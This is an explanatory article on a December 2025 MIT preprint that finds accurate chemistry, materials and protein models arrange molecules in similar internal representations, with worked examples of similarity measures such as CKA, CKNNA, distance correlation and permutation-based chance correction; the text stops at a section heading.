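# The MIT study finding that successful AI models form similar internal representations

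## The MIT study and what it compared

In December 2025, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint comparing 59 artificial intelligence (AI) models, most of them built for chemistry, materials science or biology. They found that accurate models tend to group the same molecules and materials in similar ways, whether a model receives a molecule as a line of text or a set of atomic positions. On inputs similar to the training data, a model's training data affected this similarity more than its design did.

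The study compared mainly models of matter, and the comparison covered molecules, materials and proteins, not people, places or events. Only nine of the 59 entries are general language models, the kind that runs a chatbot, and those nine are three models entered three times each. Some press reports therefore overstated the finding by claiming that AI models share a picture of the world. Soojung Yang, who led the work with Sathya Edamadaka, describes it on a personal website as a comparison of scientific models, meant to understand their shared structure and "the limits of generalization".

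The other two authors are Ju Li and Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli. Yang and Gómez-Bombarelli conceived the project, and Edamadaka ran the computations. Two shorter versions, both titled *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, appear as abstracts on the website of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One, which the authors call a work in progress, covers 49 models and two measures of similarity. The other covers roughly 50 models and three measures. The preprint has the same title and covers 59 models and four measures. Its wording is also stronger. In both abstracts the researchers report "modest" alignment between different kinds of input for molecules and materials, while in the preprint they call the models' representations "highly aligned". They promised to release their code soon on the group's GitHub page. The preprint still contains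 a journal template's instructions to authors, so they were evidently preparing it for a journal.

The AI news site The Decoder referred only to scientific models in its headline, *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter*. The broader phrase "successful AI models" fits better with a separate 2024 MIT paper by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, which compared vision and language models. That paper proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that capable models converge on one shared representation of reality. Quanta Magazine covered it in *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*.

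### Networks, layers and representations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final output is close to the right answer. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

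Each hidden layer of a model turns an input into a list of numbers, called the layer's representation, or embedding, of that input. Quanta Magazine likens reading a single layer to taking a snapshot of one brain region at one moment. Formally, a representation is a function *f* that assigns to each input *x* a list *f*(*x*) of *n* numbers, or a point in *n*-dimensional space. The length *n* differs from model to model, and the tenth number in one model's list has no connection with the tenth number in another's. So the researchers compared models by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. This agreement is called representational alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

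A network's architecture is its design, meaning how many layers it has, how they connect, and which rules its designers fixed in advance. For models of atoms, the important rules are physical symmetries. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Physicists call the energy invariant and the forces equivariant. Some architectures guarantee this behaviour for every input, while others learn it approximately during training. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and intend it for many tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained for.

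### One molecule in two forms

The form in which data reach a model is its modality. Formaldehyde, a molecule of one carbon atom, one oxygen atom and two hydrogen atoms, shows how different two modalities can be. In SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, formaldehyde is `C=O`. The equals sign marks a double bond, and the notation leaves the hydrogens out because a chemist, or a program, can work out how many the carbon must carry. The same molecule as three-dimensional coordinates, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), looks roughly like this:

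| Atom | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| O | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.21 |
| H | 0.94 | 0.00 | −0.59 |
| H | −0.94 | 0.00 | −0.59 |

The string records which atoms are bonded, but not distances or angles. The coordinates give exact distances and angles, but a model has to infer the bonds. Rotating the molecule changes the coordinates but not the string. A molecule can have more than one valid string. Formaldehyde, for example, can also be written `O=C`, so the researchers converted their SMILES strings to one standard form before giving them to the models. Proteins also have two representations: a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid, and a three-dimensional structure.

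Most of the models that take coordinates are machine learning interatomic potentials, or MLIPs. An MLIP predicts the energy *E* of a set of atoms and the force on each atom from their positions. A "conservative" MLIP calculates the force on atom *i* from the energy as *F*ᵢ = −∂*E*/∂*r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the atom's position, so the force points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. A "direct" MLIP predicts forces as a separate output, which takes less computing but does not guarantee that the forces are consistent with the energy. *Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation of Chemistry and Materials* (2025), by a group centred on Berkeley, surveys the field and sketches a path to foundation models of this type at larger scale.

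The energies that MLIPs learn to predict come mostly from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation based on the density of the electrons. DFT has many versions, which give somewhat different energies for the same atoms. An MLIP that matches its training data perfectly therefore reproduces one approximation of the true energies.

### The 59 entries

The researchers' list of models breaks down as follows.

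| Group | Entries | Families | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIPs | 34 | Orb, UMA, eSEN, EqV2, MACE, PET-MAD | 3D coordinates |
| Small-molecule models | 4 | Geom2Vec, MolFormer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT | Mostly strings |
| Protein models | 11 | ESM2, ESM3, ESM C, ESM-IF1, ProstT5, ProteinMPNN | Sequences or structures |
| General language models | 9 | DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, GPT OSS | Text |
| Random baseline | 1 | None | 3D coordinates |

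The total of 59 includes a random baseline, an entry with no training data that serves as a reference point, so there are at most 58 trained models. There may be 57, because one of the nine Orb V3 entries is labeled "Randomized", and in the text the researchers count eight Orb V3 models and refer to random baselines in the plural. But their text and list also differ on the number of EqV2 models, with eleven in the text and ten in the list.

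Many of the rest are closely related. The ten EqV2 entries are small, medium and large versions of one architecture, trained on different combinations of the same datasets. The Orb V3 entries differ in their training data, in whether they are direct or conservative, and in one other setting. Two MACE models appear twice, each time with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), apparently because the researchers took two kinds of embedding from the same network. ProstT5 and ESM3 also appear twice, once for protein sequences and once for structures.

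The three language models, all released in 2025 with downloadable weights, appear three times each because the researchers tried three prompts. One gave the model a SMILES string after long instructions to attend to chemical structure and ignore formatting. Another gave the same string after a single line telling the model that it was "a domain-agnostic scientific encoder". The third kept the single line but replaced the string with a written list of atoms and their coordinates. The researchers added the short versions because they worried that extra instructions might dilute the model's attention to the molecule. The list gives the DeepSeek model 685 billion parameters, the size of the full R1, but the researchers used a version distilled onto Llama 8B, which has about 8 billion.

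The study compared about 47 distinct trained networks, excluding the two random entries and counting each network once. By name, they fall into 19 families, or 16 if the four ESM protein models count as one family. The number of families is a better guide to how widely the agreement extends, since two sizes of one architecture trained on the same data would be expected to agree. For their summary figure, the researchers averaged the scores within each family, which stops the larger families from dominating it. Their plot of accuracy against similarity shows individual models, so models from the same family count separately there.

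Even the families are not fully independent, because they share training data. In the largest group, the MLIPs, 30 of the 34 entries list at least one of three materials datasets (MPTrj, sAlex and OMat24). Those 30 also learned energies from the same version of DFT, called PBE, with some differences in settings. The Decoder's statement that the models agree despite training on "completely different data" is therefore wrong for this group. Training data differs more between the groups in the table, some of which learned from protein sequences, chemical strings or internet text rather than crystal energies.

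The modality of one model, Geom2Vec, is also unclear. The list puts it under SMILES strings, but in their text the researchers name only MolFormer, ChemBERTa and ChemGPT as string-trained, and the paper that introduced Geom2Vec describes a network for molecular geometry. Without Geom2Vec, there are three specialised string models.

### The five datasets

To compare two models, one needs a common set of inputs. The researchers used five public datasets:

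- QM9 holds about 134,000 small organic molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen. It supplies both strings and coordinates for each molecule, which makes it the natural place to compare string models with MLIPs.
- OMol25 holds over 100 million molecular structures, many of them much larger and more complex, including pieces of biological molecules, electrolytes and metal complexes.
- OMat24 holds over 118 million structures of inorganic materials, including many that the dataset's makers pushed far from their stable arrangement.
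- sAlex is a varied subset of Alexandria, a database of roughly ten million inorganic structures at or near equilibrium.
- RCSB, the Protein Data Bank, holds over 200,000 structures of proteins and other biological molecules that laboratories have determined by experiment.

From each of the first four the researchers drew 50,000 structures, and the caption to their protein comparison gives the same number for RCSB.

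An input is in-distribution for a model if it resembles the model's training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. The researchers treat OMat24 and sAlex as in-distribution for the materials models, and OMol25 as out-of-distribution for most models. The same dataset can be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. Fifteen of the entries trained on OMat24. Meta's two UMA models also trained on OMol25, so its large molecules are in-distribution for them but not for most of the other MLIPs. QM9 falls in between, because no entry lists it as training data but several models trained on small organic molecules from other collections.

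### How the researchers extracted the representations

For each structure, the researchers ran the model and saved the output of its last hidden layer, just before the "readout" layers that turn a representation into a prediction. For the language models, they saved the last hidden state before the model began writing an answer.

An MLIP usually produces one list of numbers per atom, so a molecule of four atoms yields four lists and a molecule of twenty yields twenty. To get one list of fixed length for each structure, the researchers took the average over atoms:

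*f*(*x*) = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₘ) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of atoms and *h*₁ to *h*ₘ are the atoms' individual lists. For formaldehyde, this means adding the lists for the carbon, the oxygen and the two hydrogens and dividing by four. The researchers then rescaled each list so that its largest value was 1. Averaging makes structures of any size comparable, but it discards information about which atom contributed what. Two models could therefore represent individual atoms differently and still produce similar arrangements of whole molecules.

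UMA has separate settings for different kinds of chemistry. The researchers used its materials setting for OMat24 and sAlex and its molecular setting for QM9, OMol25 and RCSB, so its configuration is not quite the same in comparisons of crystals as in comparisons of molecules.

The choice of layer may matter more than any of this. Quanta Magazine lists it among the decisions that can change the outcome of such comparisons, along with the choice of inputs and mathematical method. The last hidden layer is closest to the prediction, so if two MLIPs both predict PBE energies, that shared task is a reason to expect similar representations there, though it might not be in earlier layers. Protein models and language models predict different things, so similarity between one of them and an MLIP is harder to attribute to a common task.

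## How the similarity of two models' representations is measured

Hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) puts it, so the MIT researchers could not compare two models by subtracting one embedding from another. If a programmer shuffles the neurons in a layer and reorders the next layer's weights to match, the layer's outputs appear in a different order, but the network makes exactly the same predictions.

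The usual method is to measure how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then compare the two resulting tables of similarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed this for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and neuroscientists were already comparing brain recordings this way. For *N* inputs, each table has *N* rows and *N* columns, so the tables can be compared even if the models' embeddings differ in length. Both models must be given the same structures, but these can be in different forms, such as a SMILES string for one model and a set of coordinates for the other.

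A similarity score has to exclude some differences between representations, and which ones to exclude is partly a matter of judgment. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the score should not change when a whole representation is rotated, reflected, or multiplied by one constant, or when its axes are reordered, none of which affects the relative distances between inputs. But they argue against excluding all invertible linear changes, which include stretching one axis a hundredfold. They prove that a score unaffected by all such changes can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also observe that the directions of greatest variation tend to be similar in networks trained from different random starting points, and a score unaffected by stretching would miss this similarity.

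The MIT study departs slightly from this ideal because it rescales each embedding to a largest value of 1, and the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, the point (3, 4) becomes (0.75, 1), with length 1.25. If we rotate the axes so that the same point is (5, 0), it becomes (1, 0), with length 1. The effect on the study's data is small, but its size isn't reported. The measures below mostly don't depend on the axes.

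### Kernels, centering and CKA

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but an invented example with one number per molecule is enough to show the arithmetic. Four molecules lie on a line in each of three models. (The example skips the rescaling step, which would turn every nonzero one-number list into 1.)

| | Methanol | Ethanol | Benzene | Toluene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6.5 |
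| A minus its mean (3.125) | −3.125 | −2.125 | 1.875 | 3.375 |
| Model B | 10 | 12 | 40 | 41 |
| B minus its mean (25.75) | −15.75 | −13.75 | 14.25 | 15.25 |
| Model C | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| C minus its mean (3.125) | −3.125 | 1.875 | −2.125 | 3.375 |

Models A and B both put the two alcohols together and the two ring-shaped molecules together. Model C has the same four positions as A, but with ethanol and benzene swapped.

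A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The MIT study uses the inner product, which multiplies two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results:

*K*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *f*(*x*ⱼ)

Here *f* is one model and *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are two inputs. A second model *g* gives a second table, *L*ᵢⱼ = *g*(*x*ᵢ) · *g*(*x*ⱼ). In model A, benzene and toluene have a kernel value of 5 × 6.5 = 32.5.

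Raw inner products depend on where zero happens to lie. If every molecule in model A moved 100 units to the right, no distance would change but every kernel value would. Centering removes this dependence. From each entry of the table one subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. With an inner-product kernel, this gives the same result as subtracting the average embedding from every embedding first. The centered value for benzene and toluene in model A is therefore 1.875 × 3.375, or about 6.33. For methanol and toluene, at opposite ends, it is about −10.55. Writing *K′* and *L′* for the centered tables, the next step multiplies them entry by entry and adds everything up:

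HSIC(*K*, *L*) = (1/(*N* − 1)²) × Σᵢⱼ *K′*ᵢⱼ *L′*ᵢⱼ

The initials stand for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which statisticians devised as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. The sum is large when pairs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. It also grows if somebody merely doubles all the numbers in one model, so centered kernel alignment (CKA) divides that effect out:

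CKA(*K*, *L*) = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) × HSIC(*L*, *L*))

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA geometrically as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables, with each table treated as one long vector. When the kernel is an inner product, the score is called linear CKA. A value of 1 means that one model's arrangement of embeddings is a shifted, rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. A value of 0 means that, over these inputs, no coordinate of one model's embeddings is linearly correlated with any coordinate of the other's.

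With one number per molecule, linear CKA reduces to the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, so the table above supplies everything needed. For A and B, multiply the centered positions molecule by molecule and add:

49.22 + 29.22 + 26.72 + 51.47 = 156.63

The squared centered positions add up to 29.19 in A and 872.75 in B. Hence

CKA(A, B) = 156.63² / (29.19 × 872.75) ≈ 0.96

For A and C the products are 9.77, −3.98, −3.98 and 11.39, which add up to 13.19. The squares add up to 29.19 in both, because the positions are the same four numbers:

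CKA(A, C) = 13.19² / 29.19² ≈ 0.20

All of the agreement between A and C comes from methanol and toluene, which are at opposite ends of the line in both. The two molecules that changed places lower the score.

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether CKA is a sensible measure by using it to match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points. CKA succeeded, while older measures often failed. The researchers also tried a kernel based on distance instead of the inner product and found similar results in most experiments.

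### CKNNA and the mutual-neighbour rule

CKA takes into account the similarity between every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) doubted that this was useful for their purposes, writing that the exact similarity between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. They had also tried CKA and seen only a very weak trend of alignment, even between models of the same modality. Their main results use a simpler score, the average fraction of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. In an appendix they introduced centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA), which combines CKA with the nearest-neighbour approach, and the MIT researchers adopted it as their main measure.

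CKNNA keeps the centered tables but drops most of their entries:

Align(*K*, *L*) = Σᵢⱼ α(*i*, *j*) *K′*ᵢⱼ *L′*ᵢⱼ

CKNNA(*K*, *L*) = Align(*K*, *L*) / √(Align(*K*, *K*) × Align(*L*, *L*))

The factor α(*i*, *j*) is 1 if input *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in both models, and 0 otherwise. "Mutual" means that the two models agree, not that *i* must also be a near neighbour of *j*. The MIT study sets *k* = 25 and usually compares 50,000 structures, so for each structure, α is 1 for at most 0.05% of the others.

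With *k* = 1, the nearest neighbour of methanol in model A is ethanol, and that of ethanol is methanol. Benzene and toluene are likewise each other's nearest neighbour. All of this holds in model B too. Each of the two pairs appears twice in the sum, once in each direction, and the factor of two cancels:

CKNNA(A, B) = (6.64 × 216.56 + 6.33 × 217.31) / √((6.64² + 6.33²) × (216.56² + 217.31²)) ≈ 1.00

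In model C, methanol's nearest neighbour is benzene and ethanol's is toluene. No molecule has the same nearest neighbour in A and C, so α is 0 for every pair and CKNNA(A, C) = 0.

A and B therefore have the same neighbours but different overall shapes. The gap between ethanol and benzene is 4 times the gap between methanol and ethanol in A, and 14 times in B. This difference lowers CKA to 0.96. When A is compared with C, the two ends of the line raise CKA somewhat but don't raise CKNNA. For this reason, researchers call CKNNA a local measure and CKA a global one.

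With only four points, both measures put the A–B pair well above the A–C pair, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it can be. Suppose one model places eight inputs at 0, 1, 3, 4, 100, 101, 103 and 104, and another uses the same positions but swaps the second input with the third and the sixth with the seventh. No input keeps its nearest neighbour, yet linear CKA is 0.999 because the gap between the two groups of four is much larger than the distances within them. Similarly, two chemistry models could both separate alcohols from aromatics but differ in which alcohols they place close together, and CKA might barely reflect it.

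CKNNA equals 1 only when the two models have identical neighbour lists and their centered kernel values are in the same proportions. A score of 0 normally means that the models share no neighbours. Values in between are harder to interpret, because the score depends on both the number of shared neighbours and the size of their kernel values, so it is not the percentage of neighbours in common. Researchers also use different formulas. Huh and colleagues, and the MIT researchers after them, center the tables and then drop the entries for non-neighbours, while Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, drop the entries first and center what remains. Small differences between CKNNA values from different papers may therefore come from the formula rather than the models.

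### Distance correlation

As a check on CKNNA, the MIT study uses distance correlation, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) developed for general statistical use in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*. It starts from the straight-line distance between each pair of embeddings, *a*ₖₗ in one model and *b*ₖₗ in the other. The study then centers each table of distances as before, subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry and adding back the overall mean. Ethanol and benzene are 4 apart in model A. Their row means are both 2.625 and the overall mean is 2.9375, so the centered entry is 4 − 2.625 − 2.625 + 2.9375 = 1.6875.

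Calling the centered tables *A*ₖₗ and *B*ₖₗ, the squared distance correlation is

*R*² = Σ *A*ₖₗ*B*ₖₗ / √(Σ *A*ₖₗ² × Σ *B*ₖₗ²)

and the distance correlation *R* is its square root. For models A and B the three sums are 538.9, 92.1 and 3,316.3, which gives *R*² ≈ 0.98 and *R* ≈ 0.99. For A and C, *R*² ≈ 0.30 and *R* ≈ 0.55. The formula printed in the MIT paper has no final square root, so on a literal reading it yields *R*². That would lower every value but leave the order of model pairs as it was.

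Distance correlation can detect relations that linear CKA misses. For example, three inputs might lie at −1, 0 and 1 in one model and at 1, 0 and 1 in another. Each value in the second model is the square of the value in the first. Because the second value falls and then rises by the same amount as the first increases, the linear correlation and linear CKA are both 0, but distance correlation is about 0.56. Székely and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, distance correlation equals 0 only when the two sets of variables are independent. With a finite sample, unrelated representations still score above 0 by chance.

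Székely and colleagues prove that if the distance correlation is exactly 1, one set of points is a shifted, rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. This is a stricter condition than the MIT paper suggests. The researchers write that as the score approaches 1, one embedding becomes a monotonic (order-preserving) function of the other. Models A and B have the four molecules in the same order along the line, so B is a monotonic function of A on these inputs, but their distance correlation is only 0.99.

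### Intrinsic dimension

Some of the study's evidence is based on intrinsic dimension, which is measured for each model separately. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, a model may represent each molecule with 500 numbers, while the embeddings vary in only about ten independent ways.

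Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, worked out an estimate that needs only two distances per point: *r*₁ to its nearest neighbour and *r*₂ to its second nearest. In *d* dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius *r* grows as *r* to the power *d*. Suppose the points are spread evenly around a given point, at least out to its second neighbour. Then the volume inside *r*₁ and the extra volume between *r*₁ and *r*₂ follow the same random distribution, and dividing one by the other cancels the density. What remains depends only on the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ and on *d*:

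*P*(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, and therefore *d* = −ln(1 − *P*(μ)) / ln μ

*P*(μ) is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most μ. In one dimension, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In two dimensions it is a quarter, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. The two distances therefore become more nearly equal as the number of dimensions increases. To estimate *d*, one computes μ for every point, sorts the values, plots −ln(1 − *P*) against ln μ, and takes the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin.

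Facco and colleagues tried this on 2,500 points scattered over a rolled-up sheet and estimated a dimension of 2.01. For a 14-dimensional cube, they got 14.09. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme outliers, they got 6.05, which is far too low. When they dropped the 10% of points with the largest ratios, the estimate rose to 22.16.

Noise causes a different problem: it can inflate the estimate when samples are large. When the same group added slight noise in 20 directions to a flat plane, samples of around 1,000 points gave the correct answer of 2. In larger samples, neighbours were closer together, so noise began to dominate the shortest distances and the estimate rose. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, later derived versions that use more distant neighbours and withstand noise better. The MIT study could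 have had this problem, since it used 50,000 structures per dataset. Its researchers repeated the estimate with another method that uses more neighbours, tried from 5 to 1,000, and settled on 50 after seeing no significant difference. This is reassuring because using more neighbours would reduce the effect of fine-grained noise.

Intrinsic dimension measures how complicated one model's arrangement is, which none of the pairwise scores can do, but it can't show whether two arrangements match. Models A and C contain the same four positions, so any estimate of dimension must be the same for both, though they share no nearest neighbours. The study's finding that different models have similar intrinsic dimensions on the same dataset is therefore consistent with a common representation, but also with many unrelated ones of equal complexity. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) describes a way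 to use intrinsic dimension to compare two representations, which the MIT researchers also tried. The results from this method agreed less well with their other measures than those measures agreed with each other.

### Information imbalance

CKA, CKNNA and distance correlation are symmetric, so comparing A with B gives the same number as comparing B with A. They therefore cannot show when one representation contains everything in another and more, which is common. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues, 2021) introduced information imbalance to detect this.

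For each input, find its nearest neighbour in model *f*. Then look up how that same neighbour ranks in model *g*: is it the closest there too, or the 7th closest, or the 3,000th? Average the ranks over all *N* inputs and scale:

Δ(*f* → *g*) ≈ (2/*N*) × (average rank in *g* of the nearest neighbour in *f*)

If nearest neighbours in *f* are also nearest neighbours in *g*, the average rank is 1 and Δ is close to 0. If the two representations are unrelated, a neighbour in *f* could fall anywhere in the ranking of *g*, so the average rank is about *N*/2 and Δ is close to 1. The MIT paper's general remark that 0 means random noise and 1 means complete alignment therefore doesn't apply to information imbalance, where 0 in both directions indicates agreement.

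The two directions together distinguish four cases:

| Δ(*f* → *g*) | Δ(*g* → *f*) | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Equivalent neighbourhoods |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | *f* contains the information in *g*, and not the reverse |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Independent |
| Similar values in between | Similar values in between | Each shares something and has something of its own |

Glielmo and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud of points that is wide in the *x* and *y* directions and a tenth as wide in *z*. Distances computed from *x*, *y* and *z* are practically equivalent to distances from *x* and *y* alone. Distances from *x* and *y* together predict neighbours in *x*, but distances from *x* alone poorly predict neighbours in the *x*-*y* plane, so the imbalance is asymmetric. Distances in *x* are independent of distances in *y*. CKA or distance correlation would return one number for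 each comparison and couldn't show which set of distances contained more information.

In the four-molecule example, the average rank from A to B is 1, the best possible. The average rank from A to C is 2.5, worse than the 2 that a random ordering of three other molecules would give. The 0-to-1 scale doesn't work with only four inputs because the lowest possible value is 2/4, compared with 0.00004 for 50,000 inputs.

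Because the measure uses ranks, stretching or compressing distances does not affect it as long as their order stays the same. *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021), which applied both information imbalance and a correlation of distances to numerical descriptions of atomic surroundings, argues that ranks therefore suit strongly curved relationships. A drawback is that the measure considers only each point's nearest neighbour in the representation where the comparison starts. The MIT researchers widened the neighbourhood and show results for 50, 200 and 500 neighbours. The models appeared to share less information as this number, *k*, increased, so an information imbalance from this study is hard to interpret without knowing *k*.

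### The study's own checks

CKNNA also depends on *k*. The MIT researchers tested this on sAlex, the dataset of inorganic structures near equilibrium, by recalculating the scores with *k* at 2, 25, 50, 100, 1,000 and 2,500. The scores rose steadily with *k*, but the ranking of model pairs from most to least alike stayed mostly the same. The choice of 25 therefore has little effect on which models come out as most similar, but scores calculated with different values of *k* can't be compared directly.

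The researchers conclude from this test that their results also apply "on a global scale". That is a lot to conclude from it, because even 2,500 neighbours are only 5% of the 50,000 structures, and CKNNA becomes CKA only when *k* includes all the inputs. Huh and colleagues did increase *k* to include all the inputs when they compared images and captions. They found that the trend they were looking for became clearer as *k* shrank and less conclusive as it grew.

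A comparison with distance correlation, which uses all pairs of inputs, provides better support. Across pairs of models, the MIT researchers found that CKNNA and distance correlation were highly correlated for small molecules, so models that agree on close neighbours also tend to agree on the overall arrangement. The eight-input example shows that this isn't guaranteed, and it may not hold for other models or inputs. For molecules unlike the training data, the study's local and global measures gave conflicting results. Gröger and colleagues also found that the two kinds of measure diverged for vision and language models after correcting for chance.

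None of these checks provides a scale for judging a single score. Models A and C score 0 under CKNNA, 0.20 under CKA and 0.55 under distance correlation. None of these is the true figure because, as Gröger and colleagues write, representational similarity has no ground-truth scale. The scores are most useful for ranking pairs of models under one measure, with the same inputs and settings.

### Similar arrangement and similar use

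All these measures compare only the embeddings, not what each network does with them afterwards. For example, two copies of model A could predict some property from the molecule's position, with the last step multiplying it by 2 in one copy and by −2 in the other. The embeddings would be identical, so CKA, CKNNA and distance correlation would all equal 1 and the information imbalance would be as low as possible, but the predictions would be exact opposites. Two models can score perfectly even if they use the same information in opposite ways, or if one of them doesn't use it at all.

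Two models can also compute the same function with embeddings that score as different. Kornblith and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible linear change to a layer's output and undo it in the next layer's weights. For example, stretching one axis a hundredfold and dividing the matching weights by a hundred leaves every prediction the same. But it changes the distances between inputs and, in general, their lists of nearest neighbours, so the similarity scores can drop.

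A high score between two of the MIT study's models means that they arrange the same structures in similar ways. Researchers use a separate test, called model stitching, to find out whether one model's later layers could work with the other's embeddings. They join parts of the two networks with a small trained connecting layer and measure how well the combination performs. Huh and colleagues quote earlier work which found that stitching reveals aspects of representations that CKA cannot.

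## How much similarity would appear by chance

Two unrelated representations usually have a linear CKA above zero. In the example with four invented molecules, CKA is a squared correlation, so accidental correlations raise it whether they are positive or negative. If we shuffle model B's four positions among the molecules at random, its CKA with model A averages 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of inputs, which gives 1/3 here. The CKA of 0.20 between models A and C, which looked like slight agreement, is therefore lower than a random shuffle would give on average. Even the 0.96 between A and B is weaker evidence than it seems, because 8 of the 24 possible orderings of B score above 0.9.

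Chance similarity would hardly matter with thousands of inputs and one number per input, but real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers per input. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gröger and colleagues, a group centred on the Swiss university EPFL, showed that chance similarity scores rise with the width of the networks and with the number of layers researchers search for a match.

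### Width and depth

The width *d* of a representation is the number of entries in each embedding. One way to compute linear CKA is to pair every coordinate of one model with every coordinate of the other, square each pair's covariance, and add up the squares. If the models are unrelated and each coordinate has unit variance, each square averages 1/(*n* − 1). Models of widths *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ have *d*ₓ × *d*ᵧ such pairs, so

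expected total = *d*ₓ*d*ᵧ / (*n* − 1)

CKA divides this total by a term that grows only in proportion to the width, so for two models of equal width *d* compared on *n* inputs, the chance level is roughly *d*/*n* while *d* is much smaller than *n*. It levels off for wider models because CKA can't exceed 1. For purely random numbers, a slightly fuller calculation gives about *d*/(*n* + *d*). Two unrelated models with 1,024 numbers per embedding, compared on 1,024 inputs, would score about 0.5.

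Width also inflates the score of models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two models that share part of their signal. If the true CKA is 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the models get wider while the number of inputs stays the same. They also compared trained vision models on a fixed set of 1,024 images and found that the score needed to beat chance rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

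In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) doubt that a calculation for random numbers explains why wider models score higher in practice, because real embeddings are far from random. They suggest that a wider network can keep the directions for different attributes of an object more separate, which makes its similarities more accurate. If so, some of the extra similarity between wide models is genuine. Both explanations could be right, since greater width could raise chance scores and also increase genuine similarity.

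Deeper networks tend to get higher scores by chance because researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 2-layer networks have 4 possible pairs of layers, and two 128-layer networks have 16,384. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 4 would average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16,384 about four. Neighbouring layers of a real network resemble each other, so the effective number of pairs is smaller, but the best match still tends to rise with depth. Deeper networks are usually wider too, so both depth and width can make a plot of best matches against model size slope upward.

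Scores based on neighbours are much less exposed. If two models are unrelated, each one's list of *k* nearest neighbours is in effect a random draw from the other *n* − 1 inputs. The expected share of neighbours in common is

chance overlap = *k* / (*n* − 1)

This formula does not include width, and researchers choose *k*. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance overlap is just under 0.01.

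### The permutation test

Rather than derive a correction for each measure, Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the data by breaking the match between the two models' inputs:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly matched. Call it *s*.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's embeddings, so that one model's embedding of methanol might be paired with the other's embedding of toluene. Each model's own arrangement of points stays exactly as it was.
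3. Compute the score again, and repeat with at least 200 different shuffles.
4. Sort the true score and the shuffled scores together and find the value 95% of the way up the list. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 scores. Call it τ.
5. Rescale the true score so that τ becomes 0 and the highest possible score stays where it was:

*s*(calibrated) = max( (*s* − τ) / (*s*ₘₐₓ − τ), 0 )

For most measures *s*ₘₐₓ is 1. After calibration, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.50, but stays at about 0.60 if τ is 0.01. When the researchers report the best match over many layers, they apply the same shuffle to all of a model's layers and record the best match each time, so that τ accounts for the increase in score that comes from searching. They found that scores were still inflated if they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

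The shuffles also give a *p*-value, the fraction of scores in the combined list that are at least as high as the true one. Of the 24 possible orderings for models A and B, only the true order, with a CKA of 0.963, and its exact reverse, with 0.966, score that high, so *p* is 2/24, or about 0.08. By the usual 5% standard, four molecules are too few to show that A and B are related.

This assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing would be equally likely by chance. If the inputs come in clusters, such as several versions of the same crystal, the shuffles have to preserve the clusters.

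### The image-text test of 2024, rerun

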